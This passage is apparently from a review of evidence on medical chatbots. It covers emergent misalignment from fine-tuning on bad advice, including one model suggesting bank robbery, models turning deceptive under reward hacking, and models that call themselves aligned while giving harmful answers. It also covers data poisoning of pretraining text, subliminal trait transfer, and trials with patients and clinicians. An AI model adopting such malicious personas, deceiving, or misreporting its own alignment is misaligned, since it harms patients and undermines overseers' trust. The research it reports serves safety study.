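Every set of wrong answers made the model misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. A model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones and are also harder for a filter to find.

Ten of the 44 test questions were about health, so the test partly overlapped in subject with the bad health advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) avoids this overlap by using 168 questions from outside the training subject. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time.

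The effect does not require a very large model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 7,000 medical questions with bad answers, and also used datasets on finance and extreme sports. According to Wang and colleagues, models with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

### Why bad advice spreads

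A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to reproduce it by learning thousands of separate false claims. It could also become more like a character who gives bad advice on purpose, which would make all the bad answers more probable at once. A language model's original training text contains many such characters, and they do other bad things too, so a model that becomes more like them could also behave badly in other ways.

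Wang and colleagues found evidence for this explanation inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models and linked them to web texts about villains and domination.

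Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a judge model designed to reward inaccurate answers, and found significant misalignment in many of the subject areas they tested. A judge that occasionally credits a false claim by mistake, like those in the rubric studies, is much less likely to make the model adopt a malicious character. When the team trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, which is closer to reward hacking, it became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned.

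### How much bad advice it takes

Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment in training sets of 6,000 health examples once 25% of the answers were subtly wrong. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the model still passed the misalignment test. They caution that 25% should not be taken as the minimum for misalignment.

The number of bad examples can be much smaller if the model is trained on nothing else. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used bad advice on cars, careers and education. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, caused at least as much misalignment as using all 5,900. Removing the most influential fifth of the career advice lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that a safety classifier rated most harmful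 made no significant difference.

Generated medical dialogues can contain enough errors to reach the 25% level, as Mistral Large's did in the colonoscopy study. But the most common error there was an omission, whereas the answers in these experiments were deliberately wrong. An unintentional omission is weak evidence of a malicious character, so training on such dialogues would more likely produce an agent that also leaves things out, though nobody has tested this directly.

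The size of the effect also depends on the model and the length of training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned in both training runs. The misalignment appeared late, so stopping early usually avoided it while keeping most of what the model had learned. In the medical experiments, early stopping worked in 67% of cases, and the harm was harder to separate from the task.

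### Correcting bad answers and deleting them

The usual response to a bad training example is to delete it. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared this with correcting it. He mixed 6,849 of Turner and colleagues' bad medical answers with an equal number of ordinary chat examples and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the result. He then deleted some of the bad answers, or had another model replace them with correct answers to the same questions:

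| Change to the training set | Share of bad answers left | Misaligned answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 28.5% |
| A quarter of the bad answers deleted | 43% | 26.8% |
| A quarter corrected | 37.5% | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 33% | 26.3% |
| Half corrected | 25% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad answers left a smaller share of bad answers in the training data than correcting a quarter of them, but the model trained after deletion was misaligned more often. The share of bad answers therefore cannot explain the whole difference, and the correct answers themselves must have helped. Epifano trained each version only three times, but correction also worked better than deletion with a second model and with financial advice.

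Filters could still help with generated consultations. Epifano's training set still contained thousands of bad answers after every deletion, whereas a good filter could leave only a few bad dialogues in a hundred. But a developer who finds a dangerous dialogue will probably gain more by correcting its advice than by deleting it, if the correction is right.

Training on correct data can also repair a misaligned model. Epifano trained the misaligned models on 1,712 corrected answers, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 28.5% to 2.4%. Correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5%, but the same number of ordinary chat examples reduced it only to 14.9%. Wang and colleagues had earlier reduced misalignment to 0.5% with 35 training steps on correct health advice, although their model had become misaligned through training on insecure code.

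The repaired models still answered new medical questions worse than the base model, scoring 10.5 to 12.8 points below its 85.5 out of 100. Multiple-choice medical exams did not reveal the damage at any stage. Every model Epifano trained scored within one point of the base model on these exams, while judge models' grades for written answers differed by more than 50 points.

Repair may also hide the problem instead of removing it. Epifano cites research by Dubiński and colleagues in which misalignment disappeared from the standard test questions but returned when a prompt resembled the original training examples. He did not test for this effect. It would matter for a medical agent trained on bad medical advice, because most patients' questions would resemble the agent's training examples.

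Asking a model about itself can't replace testing it. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a model on six kinds of bad data, including bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers but still identified themselves as aligned.

### Misinformation in pretraining text

In a data-poisoning attack, someone could plant false medical claims in the general text on which developers first train a model. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated this in a 2025 Nature Medicine study, using a popular collection of training text called the Pile. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US health agency AHRQ's PSNet, reports that even a small amount of misinformation can produce a harmful model. NYU Langone, where the research took place, puts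 the amount at 0.001% of the training data and reports that common benchmarks failed to identify the poisoned models.

This is far below the 25% in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but Alber and colleagues looked for medically harmful output, while Wang and colleagues looked for general malice. A false claim can be a tiny part of a training set and still be all that the set contains on its subject. Suppose that five of 50,000 generated dialogues concern lip swelling caused by lisinopril, and all five recommend switching to enalapril. These dialogues make up only 0.01% of the set, but the set contains no example of the right advice.

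The attack used general text written before any dialogue training, so the 0.001% figure does not apply to a set of consultations. The benchmarks' failure is more relevant because Epifano found the same weakness after fine-tuning. As a defence, the NYU team proposes checking a model's claims against a database of linked medical facts.

### Traits passed on through unrelated text

Fact-checking cannot help if the text contains no false claims. In subliminal learning, for example, a model passes on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student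 names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues, who first reported the effect in 2025, found that the teacher and student had to share a base model. AMIE met this condition because an earlier version of AMIE wrote the dialogues, whereas HuatuoGPT learned from ChatGPT but started from a different model.

Nief and colleagues show that the effect is also fragile. It appeared when they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one test, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the instructions matched those used in training, but only to 12.9% when the researchers left them out.

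The experiments used lists of numbers and harmless preferences, and Nief and colleagues did not test medical text. If the effect occurred with consultations, a teacher model that tends to reassure patients could pass on that tendency even through dialogues that passed a filter. In practice, the tendency would probably show in the dialogues, and the student model would learn it by ordinary imitation. A developer can reduce the risk of hidden transfer by generating dialogues with a model unrelated to the one in training, but the student will still imitate any reassuring habits that appear in the text.

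## Studies with the public and with patients

Medical exams did not reveal the damage that false advice had done to Epifano's models. They are also a poor guide to how well an undamaged model works when an ordinary person has to describe the problem and act on the answer. Studies with the public, clinic patients and working clinicians come closer to measuring this. The five studies below show how people interact with medical chatbots, but all of them used general-purpose models rather than models trained for medical dialogue, so they do not show what reinforcement learning from medical feedback would add.

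### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. The ten scenarios covered conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain, and included irrelevant details. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

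The team randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model from Cohere that can search the internet) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
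|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using other sources | About 45% | No significant difference |

The 45% is an estimate from the paper's odds ratio of 1.76 in favour of the control group. People with a chatbot were worse than people without one at naming a relevant condition, less likely to name the most dangerous conditions, and no better at deciding where to seek care. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

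### Where the conversations failed

In the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition 69% of the time on average, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Much of this drop came from information that users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the user never added more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

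Two people given the scenario about bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache began. Even without that detail, the advice to lie down was wrong, because those three symptoms together can mean meningitis.

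Participants then left about half of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

Training like ResidencyRL's might reduce the first kind of loss, because it rewards an agent for asking about missing facts. It seems less likely to reduce the second, because ResidencyRL's reward doesn't depend on what the patient decides to do after the conversation, and its agent loses points for telling the patient the clinician's plan.

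The participants were not ill, and they earned £2.25 for taking part. Someone in real pain might describe it more carefully, or be too frightened to describe it well. Bean and colleagues collected the conversations between August and October 2024, so the models are old, and newer ones may ask more questions. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better.

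### Simulated users as a substitute for people

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment in 300 conversations with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated users chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, compared with 43.0% for people, and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They also varied much less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none.

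The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. When GPT-4o gave the advice and simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated users' scores were unrelated to people's. These estimates are rough because each model had only ten scenarios, but Schmidgall and colleagues' psychiatric study found much the same when psychiatrists replaced simulated patients.

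Exam questions were no better at predicting how people would perform when using a model. The team selected 236 questions about the same conditions from a standard medical exam benchmark. In several cases, a model answered over 80% of the questions on a condition correctly, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the corresponding scenario right.

### AMIE with 100 clinic patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE at a Boston clinic with patients who had real complaints and appointments. Unlike the fine-tuned AMIE in the first OSCE, this version was Gemini 2.5 Pro "without any domain-specific fine-tuning", guided by prompts from the greeting to a list of possible diagnoses. The team had refined these prompts using feedback from clinicians and conversations with simulated patients.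 After 50 encounters the system had become too slow, so the team switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The study ran from April to November 2025. Participants had booked an urgent appointment for a single complaint, and clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care. The team excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who could not use a laptop or desktop computer. Recruitment was slow, and the team raised the payment for the chat from $25 to $50.

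Patients scheduled 1,452 urgent visits in that period. Of these patients, 140 agreed by phone to take part, 114 started the chat, 100 finished it and 98 then saw a clinician as planned. Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, over half of whom were above 60. In two of the unfinished chats, the patient turned out to want to discuss a concern related to pregnancy or mental health, although the clinic's records gave another reason for the visit. An agent in ordinary use would encounter such patients too, along with those the study screened out.

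A physician watched every chat live through screen sharing. The physician had to stop a chat if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if the chat caused serious distress or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end it. No physician stopped a chat.

On three occasions, however, a supervisor added or corrected something:

- One asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have.
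- One explained when the patient should seek emergency care.
- One corrected AMIE's claim that an operation the patient had already had was still to come.

Without a supervisor, the question about a possible emergency might not have been asked until the appointment, up to five days later. The count of zero covers only problems serious enough to end a chat, so it would not include a question that was missed during the chat and that the supervisor asked afterwards.

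### Diagnoses, patients' trust and doctors' opinions

Eight weeks after the appointments, three internists reviewed the patients' records to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). AMIE's first choice was right in 56% of cases.

For 52 of the 98 patients, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the reference diagnosis was a clinician's judgement. The clinicians had access to AMIE's list before they saw the patient, which could have led some of them to the same answer. AMIE was somewhat less accurate when a test had confirmed the diagnosis, though the difference was not significant.

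Physicians who did not know the source then compared AMIE's work with the clinicians' and found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the management plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had a large advantage, because they could examine the patient, open the medical records and read AMIE's interview. The team used AMIE's plans only for research.

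AMIE's confidence rose during a conversation whether or not it was getting closer to the right diagnosis. A clinic therefore could not use AMIE's confidence to decide which cases a doctor should check.

Patients had a more positive view of AI after the chat, and this lasted until after their appointment. Still, fewer than half thought the system would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE's empathy and three related qualities more highly than the patients did. The patients' ratings were also lower than those from patient actors in earlier AMIE studies. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this may reflect a basic limitation of testing with actors.

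In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's summary or transcript. In the other 44, they found the material helpful in 75% of cases and somewhat harmful in one case. In 57% of the 44, they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. In interviews, clinicians compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. The supervisors were concerned about triage in urgent cases, about AMIE encouraging anxious patients' fears, and about doctors fixating on its suggestions.

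No participant went from the chat to emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE recognises an emergency in a real patient. Patients may also have been more cooperative because they knew a doctor was watching.

### Advice that waits for a physician

Brodeur and colleagues describe existing alternatives to live supervision. At Alan Health, a physician has to rate every reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. The developers of Therabot, another chatbot, monitor all its responses and contact patients if something is inappropriate.

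In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built a version of AMIE that takes the history but gives the patient no individual diagnosis or advice. One component, a prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash, conducts the interview. Another checks each reply for medical advice, and rewrites it if necessary, before the patient sees it. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A physician later reads and edits both, then either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

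The test was an OSCE with patient actors, so it provides no direct evidence about real patients. AMIE avoided giving individual advice in 90.0% of 60 scenarios, compared with 91.7% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants under the same rules and 71.7% for less experienced primary care physicians. AMIE also covered 64.2% of the red flags that examiners considered important, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. But it still missed more than a third of them, and a supervising physician can't learn from the note about symptoms that nobody asked about.

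The physicians sent AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the scenarios. Independent raters judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in only 6.7% of scenarios and made it worse in 21.7%. They considered the physician's overall decision appropriate in half. Physician sign-off makes someone accountable for the advice, but it did little to improve accuracy in this test. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

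The delay between interview and approval also matters. An agent that may not give advice would have to detect the emergency in the case of the woman with swollen lips, break that rule and send her to hospital at once.

### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a model to advise its clinicians instead of its patients. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. The tool, AI Consult, reads their notes as they work. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before going on. AI Consult runs on GPT-4o without medical fine-tuning, and its prompt contains instructions, Kenyan guidelines and examples.

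The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to clinicians who did not. (These add up to 39,579, but the total in the abstract is 39,849.) Penda assigned the clinicians to the two groups at random. OpenAI funded the study, and its employees helped analyse and report it.

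Independent physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool, and treatment errors were 13% less common. The paper's figures imply that about 49% of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with about 57% without it. The reviewers agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. When two OpenAI models graded the notes, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 22% and 19%.

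The tool did not clearly benefit patients. In follow-up calls after eight days, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not significant, and over 60% of patients could not be reached or did not answer.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a trial to measure what happened to patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the world's first randomised trials to measure this for generative AI. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed data from 9,347 of their patients.

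| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The 95% confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The adjustment changed the result this much because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other.

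As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But clinicians with the tool were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly, and they identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes. Reviewers judged none of the deaths or hospital admissions to be related to the tool.

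### Why a clinician can use advice that a patient cannot

GPT-4o supplied the advice in Kenya and was also one of the models that failed to help the British public. Much of the difference in results comes from who received the advice.

A clinician can examine the patient and may find signs that a parent asking a chatbot at home could not report. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope when she examined a baby. She credits AI Consult with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

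A clinician can also reject bad advice. In a study by Agweyu and colleagues, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If these serious warnings went straight to patients, most patients would have no way to tell which ones were bad.

Clinicians also reject good advice. The experts rated 91.8% of the red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% fully and 57.3% in part. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified in 28.4% of cases. In the first Penda study, clinicians largely ignored the red alerts until managers began coaching them and showing them how they compared with their colleagues.

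Finally, the tool checks an interview that someone else conducted, so it can flag missing information. Penda's developers set it to give a red alert when a clinician had not recorded vital signs such as temperature. When an agent questions the patient itself, nobody checks for questions it has left out. The Penda results therefore can't show that GPT-4o would be safe if it advised the same patients directly.

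### What a run of safe encounters can exclude

Brodeur and colleagues' supervisors watched 100 chats without having to stop one. If each chat has a probability p of a serious event, the chance of seeing none in n chats is

(1 − p)^n

With p at 3% and n at 100, this is 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. With p at 1%, it is 37%. A run of 100 chats without a serious event is therefore weak evidence against a rate of 1% and fairly strong evidence against a rate above 3%. Setting the chance at 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit:

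p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Encounters without a serious event | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A 3% rate would have meant about 44 serious events among the Boston clinic's 1,452 urgent visits. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters if no events occur and about 4,700 if one does.

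The limit applies only to the kind of patient in the study and the kind of event that the supervisors were looking for. A limit on how often AMIE would miss an emergency depends on how many patients had one. As far as anyone knows, no patient in the Boston study did, so the study sets no upper limit on that rate. Showing that an agent misses fewer than one emergency in ten requires 29 emergencies without a miss, or about 1,450 encounters if one patient in 50 has an emergency.

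It can also be hard to decide what counts as an event. In the Kenyan trial, 31 of the 9,347 patients died or were hospitalized. At that rate, a study of 3,000 similar patients would include about ten such cases even if the agent did no harm. Either someone has to judge whether better advice would have prevented each case, or the study needs a control group. The Kenyan trial shows how large a study with a control group has to be.

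### New evidence for a new model

These limits apply to the system used in the encounters. When Brodeur and colleagues switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash, they expected minimal loss of performance. They may well be right, but each model handled only about 50 of the chats, so the upper limit for each model alone is nearly 6%.

Retraining raises the same difficulty, even if the product keeps its name. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o far more sycophantic, and in Murphy and Saenz's simulator a round of GRPO raised the average reward but worsened performance on high-risk cases. An agent with a record of 3,000 safe encounters could change in either way after its next round of training. That record would still give some reason for confidence if the agent's behaviour changed only slightly, but the developer would have to test the new version to find out how much it had changed.

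For part of that testing, a developer can quickly run the old and new versions on the same set of dangerous cases and look for any that the new version gets wrong. This would catch many of the changes that made the system worse, but only on the cases in the set. If the patients were simulated, the test would also have all the weaknesses that Bean and colleagues found. The developer would still have to test the new version in supervised encounters with real patients afterward.

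At the Boston study's pace, 3,000 encounters would take nearly two decades, but a larger network could be much faster. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients in 12 weeks and followed them for 14 days. At that rate, a trial could reach 3,000 encounters in about a month and have the outcomes two weeks later.
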